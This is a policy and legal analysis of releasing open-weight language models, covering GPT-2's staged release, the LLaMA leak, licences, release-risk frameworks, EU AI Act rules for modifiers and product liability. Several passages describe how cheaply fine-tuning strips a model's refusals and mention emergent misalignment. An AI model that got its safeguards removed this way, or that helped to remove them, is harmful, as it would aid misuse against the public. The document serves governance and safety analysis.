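OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in stages during 2019. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that OpenAI feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. The company therefore published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

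OpenAI used the nine months for research with four academic partners, who worked with the larger versions under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface. The Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, showing that such misuse was feasible. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts out of 10. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. It cited the small final increase and the lack of strong evidence of misuse as reasons to release the full model.

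The last increase looked small partly because OpenAI had already released the August version. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than that version, but 0.84 higher than the May version.

Other groups replicated GPT-2 during the delay, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. One student at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published their copy, partly to show that it could be done.

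It is hard to say whether delaying the release of GPT-2 prevented any harm. OpenAI monitored public forums and found that people were discussing misuse less by mid-May, and that those discussing it seemed to have little technical skill. This may be because the delay worked, or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Public forums are also a poor guide to what states or organised criminals are doing.

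OpenAI had to negotiate at length with each partner, and every additional partner made a leak more likely. The value of its delay depended on how far other laboratories had got, which OpenAI often couldn't find out. Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting researchers once for several models, as some genetic databases do. A stage also has to last long enough for people to learn something. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years, but Stable Diffusion went from research access to public release in twelve days.

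### LLaMA, leaked after a week

Meta chose gated access for LLaMA, the first of its Llama models. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that on 24 February 2023 Meta invited researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations to request the weights and accept a non-commercial licence. *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, published in Computing, reports that somebody posted the model on 4chan on 3 March for anyone to download. Users copied it to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. A programmer was soon running the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop.

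In June the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta to ask how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria. In the letter, reproduced in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023), they criticised the release's "seemingly minimal" protections and argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread. They also asked whether Meta had considered a hosted version or a sandbox, where researchers can work with a model but can't take the weights away. The misuse of LLaMA they described was fairly mild, such as automated conversations on Tinder, so the case is better evidence of the weakness of gated access than of the harm a leak can do.

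Stricter vetting would have helped, but the number of recipients also matters. Suppose each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the file, independently of the others. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent. With a hundred, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Gated release therefore suits a few laboratories with a specific need for the weights better than it suits a whole research community.

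*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose which laboratories get access if only a few can have it, partly because testers chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. A university releasing a model has a similar conflict of interest, since it may be least willing to admit the rivals most likely to find mistakes in its paper.

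### What a use-restricted licence can enforce

A use-restricted licence lets everyone download the weights and relies on the law to prevent particular uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) gives legal reasons, besides the lack of monitoring, why this is difficult. These licences are a type of copyright licence, and it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. The paper also cites an argument that the first recipients don't have to enforce the terms against later recipients, and that the developer can't sue those later recipients either.

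The terms often disappear as a model moves into products. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) compares models' licences with those of the applications that use them. When a model's licence restricted its use, the application kept that type of licence in only 0.4 per cent of cases. This probably overstates how many developers break the rules, because a licence on GitHub normally covers the application's own code, and a developer can obey a model's terms without repeating them there. But anyone who reads only the application's licence won't learn of the restrictions.

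Restrictions also get lost when people modify a model and release the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examines about two million models on Hugging Face and finds that modified versions tend to have less restrictive licences than the originals. This happens even with Google's Gemma models, whose licence requires people to include a copy of the agreement with any modified version they pass on. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises owners who need others to comply to combine the licence with a contract or gated access.

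Use restrictions influence companies, which have lawyers and money to lose. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* expects private companies to comply for that reason. A medical software company might respect a ban on unsupervised diagnosis, but a licence won't deter someone who wants help with a pathogen. A releaser can therefore use a licence to discourage careless products, but not to make a dangerous model safe to publish.

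### Two proposals for deciding who gets access

Özcan and colleagues propose that a model should be only as open as its developer can show to be safe. Most models would remain open. A frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox. If none of these options were safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

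Özcan and colleagues would have government AI safety institutes set the thresholds, with help from specialists in areas such as chemical weapons. They recommend the *safety case*, in which a developer makes a precise claim about a model's safety and supports it with evidence and argument. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable for a frontier model because nobody can undo the release. Vetting applicants and running a sandbox cost money for as long as the model is in use. A university group whose grant ends soon after the paper appears may be unable to pay for either.

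The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, explains the decision in more detail. It takes two kinds of threshold from a companion document: *red lines*, which are unacceptable outcomes, and *yellow lines*, which are early warnings. To decide where a model stands, the developer considers:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what oversight.
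- **Threat source:** who might misuse it, and what might cause an accident.
- **Enabling capability:** the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when its environment, threats and capabilities together create more risk than society can absorb. Publishing the weights reduces oversight and gives more people the chance to misuse the model, so Tse and colleagues treat an open model as crossing the threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one.

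The assessment starts before training, when the developer selects the data and estimates how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Before release, the developer attacks its own model and compares the results with existing ones. It repeats the relevant tests if it changes the training, gives the model new tools or chooses a different form of release. The model then falls into one of three zones:

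| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously modified versions | Unrestricted weights, with documentation and a way to report problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take precautions | Staged release, gated access, or hosting while the developer considers publishing the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | No release until the developer has reassessed it |

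The framework has no numerical thresholds and relies on an overall judgement, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Resilience is also hard to use as a criterion when anyone in the world can download the model. A country that screens orders for synthetic DNA can withstand more biological risk than one that doesn't, but both get the model on the same day. A cautious developer would have to plan for the less prepared country.

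Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3, made by their co-author Z.AI, as an example of a staged release. Security partners tested the model first, Z.AI then widened hosted access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But in Epoch AI's tests, the model could produce working attacks on Firefox. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Anthropic argued in September that the freely available weights pose a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but Epoch AI's results support at least part of its criticism. A developer can complete every stage and still publish a model with a dangerous ability if no finding would make it stop the release.

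More developers are setting their own conditions for release. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has published a risk framework restricting when it will open the weights of future models.

### Comparing a model with those already available

Many release decisions depend on marginal risk. Thinking Machines published its model Inkling after internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and experiments with versions that no longer refused requests. It concluded that the weights were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This comparison is sensible because withholding a model mainly hurts researchers if attackers can already download an equally useful one.

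The weakness of the marginal-risk test is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If each new model is allowed to increase total risk by up to 5 per cent, the total can double in 15 releases, since 1.05^15 is about 2.08. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. GPT-2's credibility scores showed a similar effect within a single staged release.

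A highly capable model can also pose little marginal risk. OpenAI's gpt-oss seemed to add little to what other models could do in biology, but Zhang reports that on one of the tests, the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open releases against earlier open releases "a slippery slope". It also warns against comparing open releases only with other available models, because developers can still withdraw closed models.

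Defenders reply that society's protections can improve too. If companies install security updates faster and DNA suppliers screen their orders, the same ability becomes less dangerous. This argument is good where the protections are already in place, but a developer shouldn't count on ones that people might build later.

The International AI Safety Report recommends setting a tolerable level of risk first, then measuring marginal risk against it. A developer could still compare its model with others, but only to decide about models below that level. One developer can't keep the total risk down alone. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that malicious users can switch to an equally capable model if a single developer releases one without restrictions.

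### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Amodei (2026), a prominent advocate of caution, says in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open models, and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Release decisions are harder for models that do have such capabilities.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions may move risks elsewhere without reducing them. Most countries lack the computing power to train leading models, so downloadable weights are one of their main routes to advanced AI. If developers withhold the weights and offer no supervised alternative, people may depend on foreign cloud services, choose suppliers with less oversight, or use AI without telling anyone. Regulators would then know less about how AI is being used.

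The evidence that restrictions move users to something more dangerous is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither involves withheld weights. Chips are physical goods under export controls, and the survey was about public AI tools, many of which run on their providers' machines. The replication of GPT-2 and the leak of LLaMA are better evidence that restrictions can fail, but they don't show that users moved to something more dangerous.

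Gomes also argues that restricting open weights does not address the underlying problem, because people can remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning services. In one experiment, researchers did this with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. But these services run on the provider's machines, so the provider can inspect the training examples and withdraw the modified model.

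Gomes proposes building checks into AI chips so that authorities could verify how people use the chips, but accepts that older ones would remain in use for years. The checks would have little effect on a small model like the university's, which already runs on ordinary hardware.

The paper concedes that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and predicts they would work better alongside monitored, subsidised access. For dangerous models, its argument therefore supports hosted access and well-run gated release more than unrestricted weights. The case against restriction is strongest for ordinary models, because withholding them would hurt researchers in poorer countries without making anyone much safer.

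### The university's decision under two test results

Before testing its 8-billion-parameter model, the university group sets two limits for biology and hacking. A modified copy must not be materially more dangerous than similar open models modified in the same way. It also must not give a novice usable help with a serious attack, whatever other models can do. The group will keep the second limit fixed for future releases so that it doesn't gradually rise.

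Suppose the group fine-tunes several copies of the model, using about 34 chip-hours for each, and connects them to a search engine. The copies perform about as well as other modified open models of that size. Biologists and security specialists find that the answers contain errors that would stop a novice. The model then meets both limits and belongs in the green zone.

The group should publish the weights without use restrictions on the day its paper appears. Gated access or a long delay would exclude smaller laboratories, while attackers could use an equivalent model. The group can still give the weights to two partner laboratories for a few weeks beforehand, since it can't correct a mistake after the upload. It should publish the test results, state that they cover only biology and hacking, warn users that fine-tuning can remove the refusals, and provide an address for reporting problems.

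Suppose instead that a fine-tuned copy of the model reliably corrects a novice's mistakes in a dangerous laboratory procedure, and no comparable open model can do this. The model then exceeds both limits, and the group should not publish its weights, even if the original version refuses all such requests.

A licence would not stop an attacker, and a delay would help only if defences improved enough in the meantime. The group could publish the paper without the dangerous details, let reviewers use a hosted version with filters, and allow a few vetted laboratories to examine the model in a sandbox. It should not send them the weights, because a leak could not be undone.

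The group could also train the model again without the dangerous documents. Repeating the 17-day training run would account for nearly all of the cost. If the new model passes the same tests, the group can publish it without restrictions. It should also repeat the paper's main experiments on the new model, so that other scientists have results they can check against the released weights. If a computing centre refuses to pay for a second training run, the original model should stay behind the hosted interface for as long as the group can afford to run it, then go offline.

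The decision would be harder if a larger open model already offered the same help. The university's model would then meet the first limit but not the second. Publishing it might make little difference to a well-equipped attacker, but it would give more people access to that help, because an 8-billion-parameter model is much easier to run than a leading one. As long as the group can get the chips to retrain the model, it has little reason to publish the dangerous version.

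## When someone else modifies the model

Once the university has published its weights, others can fine-tune them, rename them and build them into products. The AI Act has an article on people who modify someone else's AI *system*, but it covers modified *models* only in its recitals, according to which fine-tuning can produce a new model and a modifier's duties should be limited to the modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who has to comply after such a change.

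### The one-third test

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

This applies only to people independent of the original provider. If the university continues training its own model, or pays a company to do so, the Commission regards the result as the same model at a later stage.

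For the university's model, the threshold is

(7.2 × 10^23) ÷ 3 = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Suppose a stranger fine-tunes the model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them once. That is 5 million tokens, so the compute is

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^6) = 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP.

This is a millionth of the threshold. At the speed of the original training, it would take about eight minutes on a single chip, and it could be enough to remove the model's refusals. Even an attack of 34 chip-hours, as long as those in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, would use only about 1/4,000 of the threshold. To exceed it, the stranger would have to train the whole model on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the text the university used.

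If modifiers don't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The guidelines use these figures only as a fallback, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents them as the normal thresholds. People who build on the university's model can use a threshold about seven times higher than the fallback, because the group's paper gives the number of parameters and tokens, which lets them estimate the original compute.

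A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the change and the new training data. The copyright policy and the training summary also need to cover only the new data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier then takes on the extra safety duties and has to notify the Commission.

Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that it is unclear whether someone who substantially modifies a model from before August 2025 has to comply sooner than the original developer, whose deadline is August 2027.

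The Commission does not appear to have revised the test in 2026. The July amendment rewrote two paragraphs of the article on modified systems but did not extend it to models. CADE reports that newer answers from the AI Office link a modifier's obligations to the extent of the change and to control over the resulting system, which suggests that the office won't rely on a numerical test alone.

### Whether removing refusals is a significant change

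The one-third figure is only indicative, so a much smaller modification could still make someone a provider. Whether a third party who removes the model's refusals becomes a provider depends mostly on what "capabilities" means.

The fine-tuning changed the model's capabilities very little if "capabilities" means what the model knows, because the knowledge was already in the weights, but it changed them a lot if the word means what the model will do for an ordinary user, as with OpenAI's modified gpt-oss. Neither of the other two grounds applies, because the model performs no wider a range of tasks than before, and systemic risk under the Act requires capabilities close to the frontier, which a model with 8 billion parameters lacks.

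The European Commission is unlikely to pursue the stranger on this basis. In its published answers, it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. That is a stricter test than the guidelines' wording, but it indicates how officials expect to apply them.

Endal and colleagues, who advise companies on compliance, warn that the threshold may miss changes that take little compute but substantially affect a model's risks. They suggest that a cautious company document every modification, however small. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls for guidance that might consider how far a modifier has altered the model's behaviour or whether they have given it a high-risk use. He argues that duties should follow control and foreseeability. On that view,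 the stranger should be responsible for removing the refusals, since nobody else decided to do it.

### Hacker and Holweg's alternative

The most developed alternative comes from Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. Philipp Hacker is a legal scholar at the European University Viadrina, and Matthias Holweg is a professor of operations management at Oxford. They rank the ways of customising a model from light to heavy:

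- using the model as it is and changing only the requests;
- adjusting settings such as *temperature*, which controls how random the output is;
- *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with each request;
- custom chatbots that combine standing instructions with such documents;
- fine-tuning, including training on human or AI ratings of the model's answers;
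- *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

The ranking is only a rough guide to danger, because small modifications can have large effects. Hacker and Holweg cite research on *emergent misalignment*, in which a little fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour widely and unexpectedly. They therefore reject any rule that treats a modification as minor just because the dataset was small.

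They also reject the opposite rule, that every fine-tuned model counts as substantially modified until thorough tests show otherwise. That rule would fit the Act's concern with risk, but many small companies couldn't do the testing.

Their own test has two parts, and meeting either is normally enough to make the modifier a provider. The first is the one-third threshold. The second is *consequence scanning*, a structured review of what could go wrong because of the change. It draws on a method engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, frequency and how easy they are to notice. If the review finds a major new risk, the modifier becomes a provider however little compute it used. A significant change in any risk relevant to the Act triggers the ordinary duties, but only a change in systemic risk triggers the extra safety duties.

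The table applies both tests to the university's model.

| Change | Commission's one-third test | Hacker and Holweg's test |
|---|---|---|
| A company connects the model to its own archive | Not a model provider | Normally not a model provider |
| A company fine-tunes it on medical notes | Not a model provider | Depends on what the scan finds |
| A stranger fine-tunes away the refusals | Probably not a model provider | Normally a model provider |
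| A company trains it on another 6 trillion tokens | Model provider | Model provider |

Hacker and Holweg say that changing the weights responsible for refusals will typically be a substantial modification, even though it needs little compute.

The legal basis for this is uncertain. Article 25 covers substantial changes to high-risk systems, and Hacker and Holweg extend it to models by analogy, relying on the recital about fine-tuning. They accept that a court could conclude that the Act doesn't cover those who modify models. The 2026 amendment makes the analogy somewhat harder to defend, because legislators reopened Article 25 and still left models out of its rule on modifications.

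To support the analogy, they give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech. The original developer didn't make the change and may not know about it. If the organisation isn't a provider either, nobody has to assess the more dangerous model. The argument is good when applied to frontier models, because a provider would have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

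The argument is weaker for the university's model. If the stranger became a provider, they would have the same duties as providers of ordinary models, but only for the modification. With an Apache licence and the necessary documentation, the stranger would need only a copyright policy and a public summary of 10,000 training examples, neither of which would restore any of the model's refusals.

### Why a compute test may still be better

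Modifiers can apply a compute test before they start, using two numbers from the university's paper. A risk test requires them to judge what counts as "major", and two careful companies could disagree about the same change. The university's model is in thousands of products, so a vague rule would create thousands of small legal problems, mostly for people doing nothing dangerous.

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, so if the medical-notes company scans its model honestly, it might find a new risk and become a provider as a result. But someone who removed the refusals on purpose and posted the model under a pseudonym would probably not scan it at all.

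Measuring compute relative to the original also treats large and small models alike. When someone retrains all the weights, the number of parameters is a factor in both the original compute and the modifier's, so it cancels out. The result is the ratio of new text to old, which in the stranger's case is 5 million tokens to 15 trillion. It would be the same for a model ten times larger if the amounts of text were the same.

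The European Commission's better reason for the compute threshold is that it fits the duties it triggers. A modifier who crosses it has probably used a great deal of new data, and the copyright policy and training summary both concern training data. Compute is therefore a sensible way to decide who should document that data. Although it doesn't reliably identify who made a model dangerous, the provider's duties for ordinary models do little about danger anyway.

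The case for adding a risk test is therefore much stronger for models with systemic risk. The Commission could add one without changing the law, since its guidelines already treat a significant change in systemic risk as a separate ground. It would only have to stop describing the one-third figure as decisive.

### Article 25 and high-risk products

Compute is irrelevant to who counts as the provider of an AI system. Suppose a company builds the university's model into a program that screens job applications, which is a high-risk use. The company is the system's provider from the start because it developed the program and sells it under its own name.

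Under Article 25, a reseller that puts its own brand on a high-risk system becomes its provider. So does a customer that substantially modifies the system, if it remains high-risk afterwards. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk rules) and either affects compliance with those rules or changes the system's intended purpose.

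Someone can also become a provider without changing any software. If a company sells the model as a general office assistant and a customer's personnel department uses it to rank applicants, the customer has given it a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider. Hacker and Holweg think using ChatGPT for a first screening of a few candidates would be enough, even if staff checked the results by hand.

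Under Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council in July 2026, the first provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

The university should put such a statement on its demonstration page, which is a system. It shouldn't copy the statement into the licence for the weights as a ban on all high-risk uses, because such a broad restriction could disqualify it from the open-source exemption.

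Article 25(4) is more of a problem for the university. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The amended paragraph explicitly lists AI models, and its open-source exception still does not cover general-purpose models.

Read literally, the Act might require the university to have a written agreement with every company that downloads its weights for a recruitment tool. It is doubtful that letting strangers download a file makes the university their supplier in the Act's sense, and if the free release was not commercial, the group can argue that the Act doesn't apply to it. The maker of the recruitment tool has a more immediate problem, because it has to show that its product meets the high-risk rules and may find nobody at the university with the time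 to sign an agreement or answer questions.

These rules are not yet in force, because Article 25 belongs to the high-risk part of the Act that legislators postponed.

### When the releaser has excluded the EU

Suppose an American university releases the same file outside the EU, and a company in Lisbon builds it into a product for European customers. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market with the product, and the university is normally its provider. However, a product builder can become a model's provider without doing any training.

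But if the university has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU, the Lisbon company becomes the provider of both the model and its own product.

The company would have to summarise training data it has never seen and adopt a copyright policy for data somebody else collected. It probably couldn't use the open-source exemption, because a licence that forbids use in the EU does not give everyone the right to use the model. It might also be breaching that licence.

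The rule prevents a model from entering the EU without a provider, but it puts the duties on the party least able to perform them. A careful company would choose another model. The European group in the main example can hardly use this exclusion, because it publishes the file for European scientists to use.

Oddly, the Lisbon company takes on every ordinary duty of a model provider even though it used no training compute, while the stranger who removed the refusals probably takes on none.

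### Other rules for the person who removes the safeguards

The stranger still has some duties even though the one-third test doesn't apply. If the stranger offers the modified model to the public as a commercial chatbot, the chatbot is a system, and its provider has to follow the Act's transparency rules. Authorities have been enforcing these rules since 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rules offer little protection, because a chatbot that identifies itself as AI can still explain how to commit fraud.

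The Act's bans on certain practices apply whatever the size of the modification, and so will the high-risk rules once they take effect. Article 2(10), in the marked-up Act from Osborne Clarke (2026), exempts individuals from the duties of deployers when their use is purely personal, such as only running the modified model at home.

Outside the Act, criminal law can apply if the stranger knowingly helps someone commit an offence, although the details vary between countries. A hosting platform can remove the file under its own terms. The university can do little under its Apache licence, which permits modification for any purpose. A victim may also be able to claim compensation, whether or not the stranger is a provider under the Act.

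### The ban on nudification apps

The EU's December 2026 ban on "nudification" apps, AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, imposes duties on the application and its users. The ban does not target systems like the university's text model, so suppose instead that a research group has published an image model and somebody has built an app on it.

The ban covers placing such a *system* on the market, putting it into service, or using it for the prohibited purpose. Whether it applies to someone therefore depends on what they supplied or did.

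| Person | Position under the wording of the ban |
|---|---|
| Group that publishes only the image model's weights | Not bound, because weights alone are not a system |
| Group that commercially supplies the weights with software to run them | Bound if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and safeguards are inadequate |
| Modifier who publishes only weights fine-tuned to undress people | Not bound, for the same reason as the first group |
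| Company that sells an app intended to undress people without consent | Bound, whoever made the model |
| Business that uses any image generator to make such pictures | Bound as a deployer |
| Private person who makes them at home | Not bound by the Act, but may be committing a crime |

The app company can't defend itself by arguing that the image model came from someone else or that the company did no training of its own. An app intended for intimate images of consenting adults can be lawful, but its provider needs a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person depicted.

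The hardest question for the group in the second row is what counts as a "significant technical modification", because the ban doesn't cover a general image generator that needs one to produce the forbidden images. Switching off a filter in the settings, as users of the first Stable Diffusion could, is surely not significant. Fine-tuning is less clear. A court could reasonably consider the skill and effort involved. Training a new version might then count as significant, but loading a ready-made add-on from a website would not.

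The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A provider that runs its generator through a website may also have to follow up on reports of misuse. A group that published its files openly need only make corrections that are reasonable for that form of release, so it doesn't have to repair everyone's copies.

This is close to the position AlgorithmWatch (2026) took in April, before legislators adopted the amendment. It argued that open-source providers should not be liable when third parties misuse or jailbreak their systems, provided that the providers take appropriate precautions and the systems don't explicitly facilitate such images. The final text protects these providers only if their safeguards are adequate by current technical standards. That condition is reasonable, because a group that knows how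 easily people can remove a model's refusals shouldn't be able to rely on them alone.

Placing the main duty on the app company makes sense because it chooses the purpose, sees the requests and usually takes the money. Regulators can also act against it without deciding whether the original researchers did anything wrong. The weak point is that the ban's wording doesn't cover the modifier in the third row, who can fine-tune an open image model specifically to undress people and publish the bare weights. If the authorities shut down one app, another company can build a new one from the same weights.

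## After a harm: who can be made to pay under present law

A person harmed by something built on an open-weight model has to find a defendant and prove that the defendant broke a duty or supplied a defective product, that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. The AI Act settles none of these points, although a breach of it can serve as evidence.

### Why open weights make a claim harder

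The person who modified the model may be known only by a username. Choi (2025) points out in *Tainted Source Code* that GitHub doesn't require users to link their accounts to a real identity. A court can order a platform to hand over the information it has about an account. American courts have disagreed about whether to identify donors in suits over infected blood, but Choi finds that they have been more willing to order disclosure in more recent decisions. Even if the plaintiff learns who modified the model, that person may be a student with no assets.

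A harmful answer can come from the original training data, later fine-tuning, the product builder's instructions or a mixture of these, so each contributor can blame the others. The victim may not know which model was involved, since applications rarely keep a model's copyright notice.

Causation is even harder to prove, because a releaser has no log of what people do with the weights. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, sees a perverse incentive to release weights openly. Open release may be riskier than hosting, but it makes it harder for the victim of a cyberattack to prove which model the attacker used. Under a negligence rule, the developer must at least consider that a court may find the riskier release careless. Strict liability lacks that deterrent because it requires developers to pay for harm whether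 or not they were careless.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) imposes strict liability on manufacturers. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products, and lawyers were never sure whether it covered software.

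Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the owner's device or over the internet, and the recitals name AI systems specifically. Information, such as an e-book or bare source code, is not a product. Weights fall between the two, because they do nothing until a program runs them but then largely determine what the program does. A court would probably treat them as software, or at least as a component, which can be intangible. A victim who sues the maker of the finished product does not need to settle this question, because that company is liable for the components it builds in.

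The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. What counts as commercial is disputed here as it is under the AI Act, but the Directive's recitals are more favourable to universities. Posting software on an open repository doesn't count as supplying it on the market unless it is part of a commercial activity, and supply by non-profits is in principle not commercial. Supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges for the software or takes personal data for any purpose other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. The university could therefore lose both this exemption and the one in the AI Act if it collects email addresses for a newsletter.

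The recitals describe free software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute it. A research-only licence doesn't meet that description, and weights published without the training code might not either. As a second defence, the university could avoid liability by proving that it never placed the model on the market, because placing a product on the market also requires commercial activity.

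If a company builds the university's free model into a product and sells it, the company, not the university, is liable for damage caused by a defect in the model.

The company laboratory that releases the same file has no such protection if its upload was commercial. It is then the manufacturer of a component, and if a defect in the model made the product defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either the laboratory or the product builder. The laboratory can escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the builder's design, or that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the weights. The warranty disclaimer in its Apache licence is no defence against an injured person's claim.

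### Modified models and the problem of consent

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. If product safety law sets a threshold for a substantial modification, the Directive uses it. Otherwise, the change must create or increase a hazard and alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.

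This test doesn't depend on compute, so eight minutes of fine-tuning could be enough. A modifier who argued that the Commission's one-third test supplies the missing compute threshold would seem to have a weak case, because that test is not binding and mainly determines who has to document a model.

Under the wording about foresight, a releaser's care could help someone who later removes the model's refusals. A careful releaser will have predicted the removal, so the modifier could argue that the change was not substantial because the risk assessment foresaw it. A court should be reluctant to excuse the modifier on that ground.

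The definition of control is a bigger worry for the company laboratory. A product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" its modification, and a manufacturer can remain liable for defects caused by modifications within its control. An Apache licence authorises everybody to modify the model, so a victim could argue that the laboratory is liable for defects added by strangers. According to the recitals, merely failing to prohibit an added component is not consent, but the licence expressly permits modification. A court might well reject the argument, because permission granted to everyone is an odd form of control. Until one does, a company has a reason to hesitate before using an otherwise convenient licence.

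### Which losses count, and how victims prove them

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not support a claim by themselves. Someone who loses their savings to a scam written with a modified model would need another legal basis to recover the money.

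The Directive makes it easier to prove a defect. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, including any legal requirement to keep logs. If a case is too complex to prove in the usual way, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Someone injured by an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works internally. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

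These rules are most useful to victims who already know which product harmed them. A court can order a defendant to disclose only the evidence it has, and whoever releases weights has no logs of how others use them.

### Fault claims under national law

The Directive leaves national fault law in place, so a victim can still sue the university for carelessness. The rules, including those on claims against public bodies, differ by country.

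In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier, with rules on disclosure and a presumption about causation, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. The Product Liability Directive does cover AI systems, and it exempts free software only outside commercial activity. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, a commentary sceptical of expanding software liability, therefore goes too far in saying that the EU's liability reforms apply neither to open-source software nor to AI systems.

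The withdrawal matters for research releases. Victims get help with proof when they sue a company over a defective product, but when they sue a non-commercial releaser, such as a university, for carelessness, they have to rely on whatever help national law provides.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American product liability applies to people in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. Courts have not settled whether software is a product, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was one. Ramakrishnan argues that even if models are products, publishing weights without a commercial motive is "almost certainly not" a commercial distribution. A company that gives a model away to increase demand for its other services arguably does distribute it commercially.

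Courts could extend product liability to non-commercial releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that this would affect more people than intended, because everyone in a defective product's chain of distribution can be liable. A hobbyist who puts a free model into a free application would then be strictly liable for the model's flaws.

Under negligence law, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm normally owe others reasonable care, even if they earn nothing from it. The claimant has to prove that whoever released the model was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Courts can make exceptions to the duty for policy reasons, and a state university may have further protection because American states limit suits against themselves.

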